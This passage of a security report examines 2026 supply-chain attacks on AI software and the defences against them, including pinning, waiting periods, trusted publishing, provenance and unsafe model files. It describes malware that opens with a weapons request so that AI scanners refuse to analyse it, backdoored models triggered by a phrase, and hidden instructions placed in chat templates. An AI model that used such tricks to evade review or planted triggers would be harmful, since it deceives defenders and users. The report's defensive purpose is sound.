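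The malicious code in the mistralai package ran only on Linux and only when the package was imported, so installing the package without using it did not trigger the code. When triggered, it downloaded a credential-stealing program called transformers.pyz. LiteLLM notes that this name resembles that of a widely used Hugging Face library and would not stand out on an AI team's server. On machines that appeared to be in Israel or Iran, the program also had a one-in-six chance of deleting everything. The attackers made much the same change to the Python package of Guardrails AI, whose software checks model outputs. Mistral's npm packages used install scripts instead, so a company that blocked such scripts would have stopped the malicious code in the JavaScript packages but not in the Python one.

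From the outset, a later variant called Hades ran when Python started or when an infected package was imported. SC Media describes two batches, one of 37 malicious files across 19 PyPI packages and another of 23 package versions. The batches included real bioinformatics tools, such as embiggen and pyphetools, and new packages with names that suggested AI tools, such as langchain-core-mcp. Many used a .pth file to run whenever Python started. Others hid malicious code in compiled files, which a scanner that reads only Python source code would miss.

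The Hades code opened with a request for help in making biological and nuclear weapons, apparently so that an AI system asked to analyse the file would refuse, but ordinary scanning methods still worked. TeamPCP had already published the worm's source code, so somebody else may have created Hades. The security company Socket counted 473 malicious files from this family of attacks on npm and PyPI after 1 June 2026.

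### Pinning, mirrors and install scripts

Pinning package versions is the easiest control to adopt. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package in a project, including transitive dependencies, and the installer rejects any package that does not match. A new malicious release therefore has no effect on the project until someone updates the file. In its incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version at the time of the March attack. The rest had pinned an older version and received clean code.

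A version number alone gives weaker protection than a hash. One release on PyPI can contain several files, and until July 2026 an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old release. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. The command "pip freeze" records versions without hashes, so its output is not a proper lock file.

Pinning matters even for reviewed code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a SafeDep demonstration that used a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load. The script named a dependency without fixing its version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious version did not exist yet. An attacker could publish it later, and the script would fetch it on its next run.

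Pinning a package to one version keeps out fixes as well as malicious updates. It also preserves a package that was already malicious when the team pinned it, so a project still needs a safe way to move to newer versions.

An internal mirror is an organisation's own package server, from which all its machines install packages. If pip installs only from the mirror, an attacker cannot substitute a package by registering an internal name on PyPI. This restriction would have blocked the torchtriton attack. A mirror also blocks packages with invented or lookalike names if staff approve each new package before adding it. Many mirrors fetch whatever a developer requests, so they don't protect against these names.

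Somebody has to run the mirror and approve requests quickly enough that developers don't try to bypass it. The mirror must also delete any package that the public registry deletes. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the major mirrors of PyPI. A national facility that is cut off from the internet needs a mirror anyway, so its main extra work is approving requests.

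Turning off install scripts blocks the method attackers use most on npm. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that almost every worm and credential stealer that hit the registry since late 2025 ran during installation. Version 12 of npm, released in July, blocks install scripts unless a project approves them. This would have stopped the scripts in the Axios, Mastra and AntV packages, as long as nobody had approved them.

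Some packages need to compile code during installation and fail until someone adds them to the list. Developers who approve every package just to clear the errors lose this protection. Even with scripts off, a dependency that npm fetched directly from a Git repository could run commands by changing which program npm used to fetch it, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). Version 12 also refuses these dependencies by default, which blocks a route attackers have used. Nearly all the malicious AntV versions also pointed to a second copy of the worm on GitHub. These defaults do not affect code that runs at start-up or import.

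### How long to wait

A waiting period keeps a project from installing a version until it has been public for some days, in the hope that somebody will find and remove a malicious version in that time. Most major package managers for JavaScript and Python added this setting between September 2025 and mid-2026. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026. Before that, few projects set a delay. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Of the adopters that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days.

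A waiting period avoids an attack if the malicious version is removed before the wait ends, so we can test a choice of waiting period against published times for how long malicious versions stayed available. The table uses PyPI's times for LiteLLM and Telnyx, PyTorch's for torchtriton, and Vanderlee and Carrera's for Axios. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the time for debug and chalk, and *Dependency cooldowns* gives the time for Nx, a JavaScript build tool. The xz and SolarWinds attacks went unnoticed for weeks or months, so a shorter wait would not have avoided them.

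| Attack | Time from release to removal or disclosure | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| debug and chalk, 2025 | about 2 hours | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| Axios, 2026 | under 3 hours | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| Telnyx, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| Nx, 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | avoided | avoided | avoided |
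| torchtriton, 2022 | about 5 days | missed | missed | avoided |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | missed | missed | missed |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | over 8 months | missed | missed | missed |
| **Share avoided** | | **5 of 8 (63%)** | **5 of 8 (63%)** | **6 of 8 (75%)** |

The result for torchtriton is generous. People who install a nightly build want today's version, so they would probably have switched the wait off.

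Eight famous cases are not a random sample, but larger counts support the same conclusion. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases, or 88%. The one-day default in pnpm, a popular alternative to npm, is not strict, because it accepts a newer version when no older one fits. William Woodruff, an early advocate of waiting periods, examined ten attacks and found that the danger lasted less than a week in eight of them, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026).

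Most of the benefit of waiting to install a new release comes from the first day. In the table, a three-day wait avoids no more attacks than a one-day wait, but it leaves a margin for slow detection. PyPI (2025) says it dealt with 92% of malware reports within 24 hours, which doesn't include the time before somebody files a report. Three days seems a sensible minimum, and a week suits components whose compromise would affect many systems, provided that security fixes don't have to wait.

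Attackers can adapt by making their malware harder to detect. In a PyPI campaign that began in September 2026, the malicious code stayed encrypted unless a particular part of the requests library was already loaded in the same program. The code ran when a developer used the package with that part of requests, but a scanner that tested the package alone did not detect it. Waiting a week before installing a package does little to protect against malware hidden this way.

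Waiting also raises a moral objection. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that it works only because less careful people install the new version first and get hacked, and that if everyone waited, the malware would just be discovered later. Woodruff replied, in a discussion that carlana opened under the same title, that security companies scan new releases because they have a financial interest in finding malware, and that they caught the recent attacks without needing victims. Microsoft's detection of the malicious Mastra dependency within six minutes supports this. PyPI's account of the LiteLLM attack fits less well, since reports from 13 concerned users sped up the removal. Woodruff seems mostly right about crude malware, but if everybody waits, detection will depend heavily on how good the scanners are.

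### A fast path for security fixes

A waiting period also delays repairs. Attackers exploited one flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure, so a company that made every update wait three days would have left its gateway open to them. Dependabot and its rival Renovate therefore exempt security updates by default. Those exemptions cover only the updates that these services propose, so an organisation also needs a procedure of its own:

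1. A scanner compares the lock files every day with a public database of known flaws, and reports any match.
2. An engineer confirms the flaw from a source other than the package's own page, because someone who has hijacked the package could announce a false emergency. If the team can switch off the vulnerable feature, the fix can wait as usual.
3. The engineer exempts one exact version of one package.
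4. The engineer compares it with the version in use. A small fix rarely needs a new dependency or install script, and the Axios and Mastra attacks added both.
5. A machine without credentials installs the new version and tests it. The team then deploys it, records its hash in the lock file and removes the exemption.

An exemption from the wait can easily be too broad. PyPI's guidance shows how to set the wait to zero for a single pip command, but this also allows any brand-new dependency that the command installs. Tools such as uv and pnpm can exempt one package and keep the wait for all others.

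Other controls can block fixes too. An optional rule in pnpm rejects a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier release. The rule blocked a security fix for semver, a very common library, because a maintainer had published it by hand. Santos-Grueiro found 994 projects that had written an exception for that version.

### Installing without credentials

The remaining control limits the damage when a malicious package gets through. The organisation installs packages in an isolated environment, such as a container, that holds no credentials and can connect only to the internal mirror. This leaves little for a malicious install script to steal and prevents it from sending data to the attacker. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend build machines that are wiped after each job, so that malware cannot remain on them for the next job.

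Keeping credentials away from package installation is fairly easy on a build server, although a project with private packages still needs a credential to fetch them, which should be read-only. It is harder on laptops, because developers stay logged in to the services they use all day. Coding agents are good candidates for isolation, since they may install packages without anyone reading the command first.

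Installing a package in isolation does not make it safe to use afterwards. The malicious mistralai package would have installed without any sign of an attack and then run on the live server, which holds the credentials the application needs. A team can catch some malicious packages by importing each new package in the isolated environment and watching for unexpected connections. It can also use a firewall to limit the live server's connections to the addresses the application needs. The mistralai code had to download its credential stealer from the attackers' server, and such a firewall would have blocked the download.

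## Building and publishing software

Every package a team installs came from someone's build pipeline, and a company or ministry that writes its own AI software has to run one too. A workflow file, stored with the source code, lists the commands the pipeline runs when a developer changes the code. A service such as GitHub Actions or CircleCI runs those commands on temporary machines.

### Why attackers want the pipeline

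Attackers can do more damage from a pipeline than from a developer's laptop, which usually gives them only one person's credentials. Through the pipeline, they can publish a release as the project itself, and everyone who installs it runs their code. The scanner ranked first among the bank's components for this reason.

Intruders are also harder to notice in a pipeline because it runs other people's code many times a day with nobody watching. The service usually deletes the machine after each run, along with much of the evidence. Investigators believe TeamPCP chose developer and security tools because these tools often run with high privileges and can read sensitive credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026).

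A build pipeline can sometimes obtain credentials that are not stored in it. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. The malicious code copied stored passwords and keys and also requested new identity tokens from Azure and GitHub (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, 2026). StepSecurity, one of the companies that caught the attack, cautions that nobody has confirmed that any of these requests succeeded. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argues that a build system with this ability "is itself a credential". If a team replaces its stored passwords after such an attack, the intruder may still be able to request new tokens.

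The owner of a project's GitHub account can rewrite its workflows and turn off their protections, so an attacker who steals a token from the owner's laptop can take control of the pipeline.

### March 2026: a scanner that could read the publishing token

Trivy, the scanner behind the first LiteLLM attack, is a free Aqua Security tool that checks software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026, TeamPCP published a malicious version, 0.69.4, using aqua-bot, an automated account that Aqua had not fully secured after an earlier breach. The attackers also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). A timeline by the software vendor Future AGI gives the figure as 76 of 77 tags and the time of the attack as 17:43 to 20:38 UTC.

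A tag is a label that maintainers can move from one version of the code to another, so a project that had pinned trivy-action to a numbered tag could still have run the malicious code. To stay on clean code, it would have needed to specify the hash of a commit (a recorded state of the source code). Four days later, TeamPCP moved all 35 tags of a similar step for the KICS scanner.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without fixing its version at all. The company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, named three causes of what followed:

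1. All the steps on CircleCI shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for other steps.
2. The credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries were long-lived and sat in environment variables.
3. The pipeline did not pin Trivy, so it picked up the compromised version.

Either pinning Trivy to a known clean hash or running it in a separate environment without credentials would have stopped this attack.

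The attackers used the stolen PyPI token to bypass LiteLLM's pipeline and upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, followed by version 1.82.8 at 10:52. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its source repository, so a developer who inspected the project on GitHub would have seen nothing wrong. LiteLLM's official container image was also unaffected because it fixed its dependencies at specific versions and did not use the compromised packages.

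The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 was in the gateway component and ran when a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which made the malware run whenever Python started. This change exposed the attack, because the malware started a new Python process, which read the .pth file and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. A developer named McMahon traced the crash to a 34,628-byte file in the new package and published the finding on FutureSearch's website, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

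### How many people installed the March versions

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours 32 minutes, which would put the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC. This figure deserves the most weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the records. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and Future AGI puts the quarantine at about 11:25 UTC, which implies roughly 45 minutes. Others give two to three hours.

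The download numbers also favour the longer period. People and automated systems were downloading LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day. In 40 minutes that comes to:

3,400,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 94,000 downloads

This is an upper bound at the average download rate, because it assumes that every download fetched a malicious version. PyPI estimated that only 40 to 50% of installations were fetching the newest version, which would reduce the total to between 38,000 and 47,000. Yet PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, the same calculation gives about 359,000 downloads, including 144,000 to 179,000 of the newest version. That range is much closer to PyPI's count. Traffic varies during the day, but probably not by enough to reconcile the 40-minute figure with the count.

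Anyone checking their own systems should use an even longer window. LiteLLM told users to look for installations up to 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the files.

The number of infected machines was probably well below 119,000. A build server may download the same package dozens of times a day, and mirrors and security scanners download packages without running them. Version 1.82.7 did nothing on a machine that never loaded the gateway component. Download counts can also be too low, since a company's internal mirror can download a package once and pass it to hundreds of machines.

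The stolen data gives a better idea of how many organisations the attack affected. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. These figures may include organisations that didn't install LiteLLM that morning, because a company's domain can appear in the archive if a contractor's machine held one of its passwords.

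### Publishing without a stored password

The attackers could use LiteLLM's PyPI token days after stealing it because it was still valid. Trusted publishing is a way to release packages without keeping such a token. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023), by the security company that helped PyPI build the system, explains how it replaces a shared secret with proof of identity. On GitHub it works like this:

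1. The project's owners tell PyPI once which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it an identity token, a signed statement that names the repository, the workflow and the particular run.
3. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with those the owners registered.
4. If they match, PyPI issues a publishing token that expires after 15 minutes.

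A token the attackers stole this way on 19 March would have been useless on 24 March. But trusted publishing alone might not have protected LiteLLM. If the malicious scanner had run in a job with permission to request an identity token, it could have requested one and published a package immediately. The project also needs to publish from a separate job and give only that job the permission.

With trusted publishing, PyPI verifies that a request came from the registered workflow. It does not check whether someone altered the workflow beforehand or whether a tool inside it is malicious. Switching to trusted publishing also doesn't revoke a project's earlier tokens, so the owners have to do that themselves.

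After the March attack, LiteLLM began moving to trusted publishing and split its pipeline into four isolated stages for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. It deleted about 6,000 old branches, which are parallel copies of the source code that can carry their own workflows. It also adopted zizmor, a tool that searches workflow files for unpinned components and leaked credentials.

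### What signatures and SLSA levels prove

LiteLLM also started signing its container images with Cosign, a common open-source signing tool. The publisher signs an image with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed the image and that nobody has altered it since. Signed software can still be unsafe if it was compromised before signing, as the SolarWinds and xz attacks had already shown.

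The user also needs a trusted source for the public key. LiteLLM recommends taking it from a specific commit in its repository, because an intruder who controls the repository could move a tag to a commit with a different key. In keyless signing, the pipeline instead gets a certificate that lasts a few minutes and names the workflow. It signs with a temporary key, discards it and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no permanent signing key to steal, though a compromised pipeline can still sign whatever it builds.

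A provenance attestation contains more than a signature does. It is a signed statement of where, how and from what source someone built a file. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of standards that grades how well a build process protects this statement. Its build levels are cumulative:

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
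|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a record of its source and steps | Finding mistakes and tracing a file to its source | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | Detecting a file that someone altered after the build or uploaded from a laptop | Code inside the build may interfere with the record |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the project's own commands | Stopping one build from tampering with another, or a malicious tool from forging the record | The source, a dependency or the workflow may be malicious |

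Suppose the bank's developers build a chatbot at level 3 and one of its dependencies contains a credential stealer. The build service will correctly record the bank's repository, the commit and the workflow, but the chatbot will still contain the credential stealer. The levels measure how far a user can trust the build record, not whether the code is safe.

Provenance would still have been useful in March. After the attack, LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA provenance so that users could verify that a release came from the company. The malicious versions would have failed this check, because the attackers uploaded them from outside the pipeline. A user who required provenance could also have rejected the malicious versions of Axios, which the attackers published by hand.

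### May 2026: valid provenance on malicious packages

The 11 May 2026 attack on TanStack got past both trusted publishing and provenance. The malicious versions went out through the project's own workflow and carried valid SLSA provenance. The attackers did not need a maintainer's password or a stored npm token.

The attackers apparently got in through the build cache, where a project keeps downloaded packages so that each run doesn't have to fetch them again. A TanStack workflow that tested changes proposed by outsiders could write to the same cache that the release workflow read. The attackers proposed a change that put malicious files in the cache. When the maintainers later merged ordinary work, the release workflow loaded those files in a job that had permission to publish. The malicious code then used the job's short-lived identity to release the packages.

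Every check on the publisher's identity was correct, because the packages did come from TanStack's repository and workflow. The optional pnpm rule on evidence of origin would not have blocked them either, since that evidence was as strong as before.

The fault arguably lay in how the project applied SLSA rather than in SLSA itself. The third level forbids one build from placing false entries in a cache that another build uses, and a pipeline that followed this requirement would have been much harder to attack. This doesn't help users much, because they can check the signature on a provenance statement but can't easily tell whether the project's caches are properly separated.

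A similar attack hit AI software well before this, in December 2024. Attackers compromised the release process of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognising objects in images, and used it to distribute a cryptocurrency miner. They exploited an unsafe workflow that handled changes proposed by outsiders, and then the project's cache. The first two malicious versions went out through the official workflow, although the project already used trusted publishing. Two more followed within days, apparently published with a PyPI token that the project no longer needed but had not revoked.

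Provenance helped people investigate the Ultralytics attack. The first two malicious versions had attestations, which pointed investigators to the workflow, while the later two had none, which suggested a stolen token. The distinction matters because repairing a compromised workflow and revoking a stolen token are separate fixes, and neither solves the other problem.

A project that accepts contributions from strangers should completely separate testing from publishing. A job that runs an outsider's code should have no credentials and should not be able to write to anything that a release job later reads. The release job can also build from an empty cache, which is slower but prevents an attacker from tampering with the release through cached files.

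### October 2026: an attacker with the owner's token

By October, LiteLLM's release process was much stronger than in March. Releases went through a private repository and trusted publishing, the company signed its images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The attackers bypassed all these controls with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May.

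*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the company's final account of the attack. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform was committed to a public repository. The platform was an experimental system that let AI agents propose code changes. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

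The master key worked for another 136 days before the attacker used it. It gave access to the Agent Platform, which stored a GitHub token so that its agents could submit their work. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and was not limited to particular repositories. It should have belonged to a separate service account with access to only a few. Because GitHub issues this kind of token after a person has passed two-factor authentication, the attacker could make even sensitive changes without passing that check.

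The times below come mostly from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key in a public repository |
| 10 October, 22:11 to 22:12 | The attacker runs workflows on temporary branches to steal more credentials, then deletes the records |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the source that the release pipeline uses |
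| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the malicious container images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
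| 14:20 | The last malicious image tags are gone from Docker Hub |

The workflows run on 10 October gave the attacker two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had deleted thousands of old branches in the spring, but an intruder could still create new ones and use them to run workflows that read the project's secrets. The security company Socket found traces of these runs, and *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) described them after the attack. An alert about unfamiliar workflows could have given LiteLLM 11 days to respond.

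On 21 October the attacker first tried to change the release process by the normal route, but could not get the approval that the repository's new defences required. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the pipeline take its source from Berri-AI/litellm, a copy of the real BerriAI/litellm with a hyphen added to the name.

A release still needed approval. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed its rule about the office laptop so that it could publish bug fixes more often, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. The pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version as it would any other.

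The relaxed rule probably mattered less than the unrevoked key and the owner's token. The attack could not have happened as it did without both the key and the token. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the token to remove the rule, so the original rule might have forced the attacker to make one additional noticeable change. Wang also suggests that the attacker used two engineers' accounts to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

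The March reforms did not prevent the October attack because they mostly limited what a malicious tool could do inside the pipeline. They gave much less protection against someone who could change the pipeline and its rules. LiteLLM concluded that the attack shows the danger of not replacing a key that may have leaked.

Early news reports carried LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack, which the company corrected on 23 October. Two days earlier, it had thought that the attacker exploited a recently patched flaw and found the GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal gateway, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can sometimes leave them. The attack did not begin with tokens in logs, but logs are still worth checking for them.

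Several security companies detected the malicious LiteLLM release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour 43 minutes. The rest of that time was spent reaching people who could remove it. The release came out at 4:40 a.m. in California, and the container images stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the staff who had access to the container registry.

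*How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. At Socket's figure of 23 million downloads a week, the package would normally receive about 235,000 in that time, so roughly one in five downloads was malicious. In the March attack, the share was about one in three. It may have fallen because more users had pinned their versions or adopted waiting periods, but two attacks are too few to be sure. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have avoided both attacks.

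LiteLLM replaced its image signing key on 23 October, so users who had stored the old public key needed the new one. The company published the new key's fingerprint on 30 October so that they could check it. LiteLLM reports that it switched to keyless signing in November. This removes the need to store a signing key, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the pipeline did the signing.

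### Checks a reviewer can make

A reviewer who wants to use a package can start by checking that its provenance is valid and names the source repository the organisation expects. A program should compare the repository's name, character by character, with the expected one. In October, the build records for LiteLLM's container image named the lookalike repository. An exact comparison would have caught the extra hyphen, which a person could easily have missed.

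The reviewer can also compare the files in a package with the project's public source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a commentary on the March attack, treats a mismatch as a warning sign. After that attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the matching commits and found the releases clean. This method would also have worked in October, because the source code LiteLLM had tagged as 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, while the package contained three extra files that ran when Python started.

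| Attack | Was provenance missing or invalid? | Did the recorded source look wrong? | Did the package differ from the public source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, March 2026 | yes | no record | yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | yes, but LiteLLM had not yet adopted it | no record | yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | no | no | yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | no | yes, for the container image | yes |

Comparing files is the only check in the table that would have raised an alarm in all four cases, but it takes more work than the others. It is fairly simple for a Python package made up of readable files. Many JavaScript packages and all compiled programs differ from their source even when nothing is wrong, so the reviewer has to rebuild them, which works only if the build is reproducible. The comparison also fails if the attacker puts the malicious code in the real repository. The October attacker had enough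 access to do that, but may have used a lookalike because a change to the main project would have attracted attention.

Someone who reviews an organisation's own pipeline can look at much more than the finished package. These checks follow from the cases above:

1. **Who can change the release process?** List every account and token that can edit the release workflow or switch off its protections. No automated service should hold an owner's token.
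2. **What can each job read?** Give a test job a harmless dummy secret from the release job's settings, and confirm that the test job cannot read it. Do the same from a new branch, and check that jobs running outsiders' code cannot write to the release cache.
3. **Which tools have movable versions?** Search the workflow files for tags and for tools without a fixed version, including scanners, and replace them with hashes.
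4. **Has the team really revoked exposed keys?** Take the last few keys that leaked, or that the team stopped using, and try them. A closed ticket is not enough evidence, since LiteLLM had also marked its master key for revocation.
5. **Which rules has the team relaxed?** Every temporary exception needs an end date and a named person who will restore the rule.
6. **Where do the logs go?** Copy them immediately to a system that the pipeline's administrators cannot alter. The October attacker deleted records of the release within 15 minutes of publishing it.
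7. **Where can build machines connect?** The credential stealers in the Microsoft package and in LiteLLM's October workflows both sent data to a free public service for receiving web requests. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked this.

The reviewer should also test the alarms by switching off branch protection on a spare repository at night and measuring how long someone takes to respond. In October, 91 minutes passed between the first changes to LiteLLM's release pipeline and the publication of the malicious package. An engineer alerted at the start of that period could have stopped the release, provided their own access did not depend on an account the attacker controlled.

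## Accepting models and datasets from outside

A reviewer cannot check a model against its source code the way they can check a software package. An organisation that downloads a model faces two dangers. The model's files may contain code that runs as soon as a program loads them, or the files may load safely and the model may behave badly later, for example by calling a fraudulent payment harmless whenever a certain phrase appears in it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats code hidden in model files as ordinary malware, which security tools already look for. Bad behaviour that a model has learned contains no malicious code for those tools to find.

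### Why loading a model can run code

A model in a computer's memory is a set of objects, mostly large tables of numbers. To store or share the model, a program turns those objects into a file, a step called serialization. Another program later rebuilds them from the file. For years PyTorch did this with pickle, a general-purpose format that comes with Python.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. Some instructions name a Python function and the values to pass to it, and Python calls that function while it reads the file. Pickle needs this ability because Python can rebuild many kinds of object only by running code. A legitimate model file uses it to call the function that recreates a table of numbers, but a malicious file can call one that runs commands on the computer. Those commands run before anyone uses the model, with the privileges of whoever loaded the file,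 and the model may then work normally.

According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers reported in February 2024 that roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, stores a model's numbers without executable instructions. The file starts with a header that lists each table's name, shape, number type and position, and the rest is the numbers. The program that reads the file copies the numbers into memory and never calls functions specified by the file. A bug in that program could still cause problems, as with any format.

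A model format can be unsafe even if it does not use pickle. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, has its own format, which stores a model as a graph of operations, and its security documentation warns that TensorFlow models are programs. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) showed that some of these operations can read files or send data over a network.

### What safetensors leaves exposed

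Safetensors protects only a model's weights, but a model repository usually contains other files too. If a model has an unusual design, its repository may include Python files that define it. The popular Transformers library runs those files if the developer turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, so a model with safe weights can still run an attacker's code. Configuration files, which tell the library how to assemble the model, can also be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on malicious configurations that cause code to run during loading without any change to the model file.

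The chat template is a small piece of code that arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages in the layout the model expects. It runs on every request, so someone who edits it could add a hidden instruction to every conversation without changing the hash of the weights.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines a similar weakness. It reports that changing only the code and configuration around text and image models reliably altered their output in fifteen deployments. It also observes that developers routinely verify weights and program files but rarely protect these text files. An organisation should record a hash for every file in the repository, which takes hardly more effort than hashing the weights alone.

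The name of a model can also lead to the wrong files. A hub identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets somebody else register the name, that person can upload a different model at the old address. Programs that still use that address will download it. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in 2025 with models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services offered. Hugging Face's documentation recommends fixing downloads to one commit, which would make a program fail rather than download the replacement. Keeping a copy on an internal mirror is better still, because the program would keep working.

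### The repository with 244,000 downloads

In May 2026 a malicious repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list without using any of these methods. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, published the original report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository copied the description of a real OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, almost word for word, adding only an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

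The script first printed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, this installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS the command failed silently, so the attack threatened developers' own computers more than the Linux servers on which most models run. The attacker could change the command at any time without touching the repository, and a scan of the repository would not have covered the program that stole the data.

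The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026) lists the download figure among the year's most serious exposures. But HiddenLayer, which gives no count of infected machines, says the numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. Likes and downloads are poor evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker can fake them quickly.

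### How common unsafe models are

The 16,977 flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 study came from a database run by Protect AI, a company whose scanner checks Hugging Face. The researchers took their list in January 2026, and it equals about 0.7% of the 2.5 million public models on Hugging Face a month later. Since a flag does not prove malice, the share of models that someone deliberately made harmful is probably much smaller.

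The number of references to these models in public code also somewhat overstates the danger. Nguyen and colleagues found 21,313 references, but the most frequently referenced model, with 976, was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Most of those 976 references were in automated tests.

To see how developers load flagged models in real programs, the researchers excluded test files, which left 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They traced each model's name through the program to the function that loads it. They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw, and in 553 of them nothing prevented the flaw from taking effect. Of these, 533 involved files that can run code when loaded. In 272 of those, the loading function had no safety setting, and in the other 261 the developer had left the setting out or turned it off. In another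 48 places, developers had switched on trust_remote_code.

The figure of 261 is probably too high. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default let a pickle file call only a short list of approved functions, so a program that omits the setting is protected if it uses that version or later. Nguyen and colleagues also analyzed the programs without running them, so they could not tell how many of these loads ever happen. Still, in all the recurring patterns they examined, they found no code that checked a model's hash or origin before loading it.

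Unsafe formats also persist when people adapt a model. Of the 24 models that others had built from the popular sentiment classifier, only four had moved to safetensors.

### What file scanners miss

A typical scanner reads a model file without loading it and looks for functions that malware is known to use. This catches careless attackers, but it fails when an attacker finds a function that does the same job and is not on the scanner's list.

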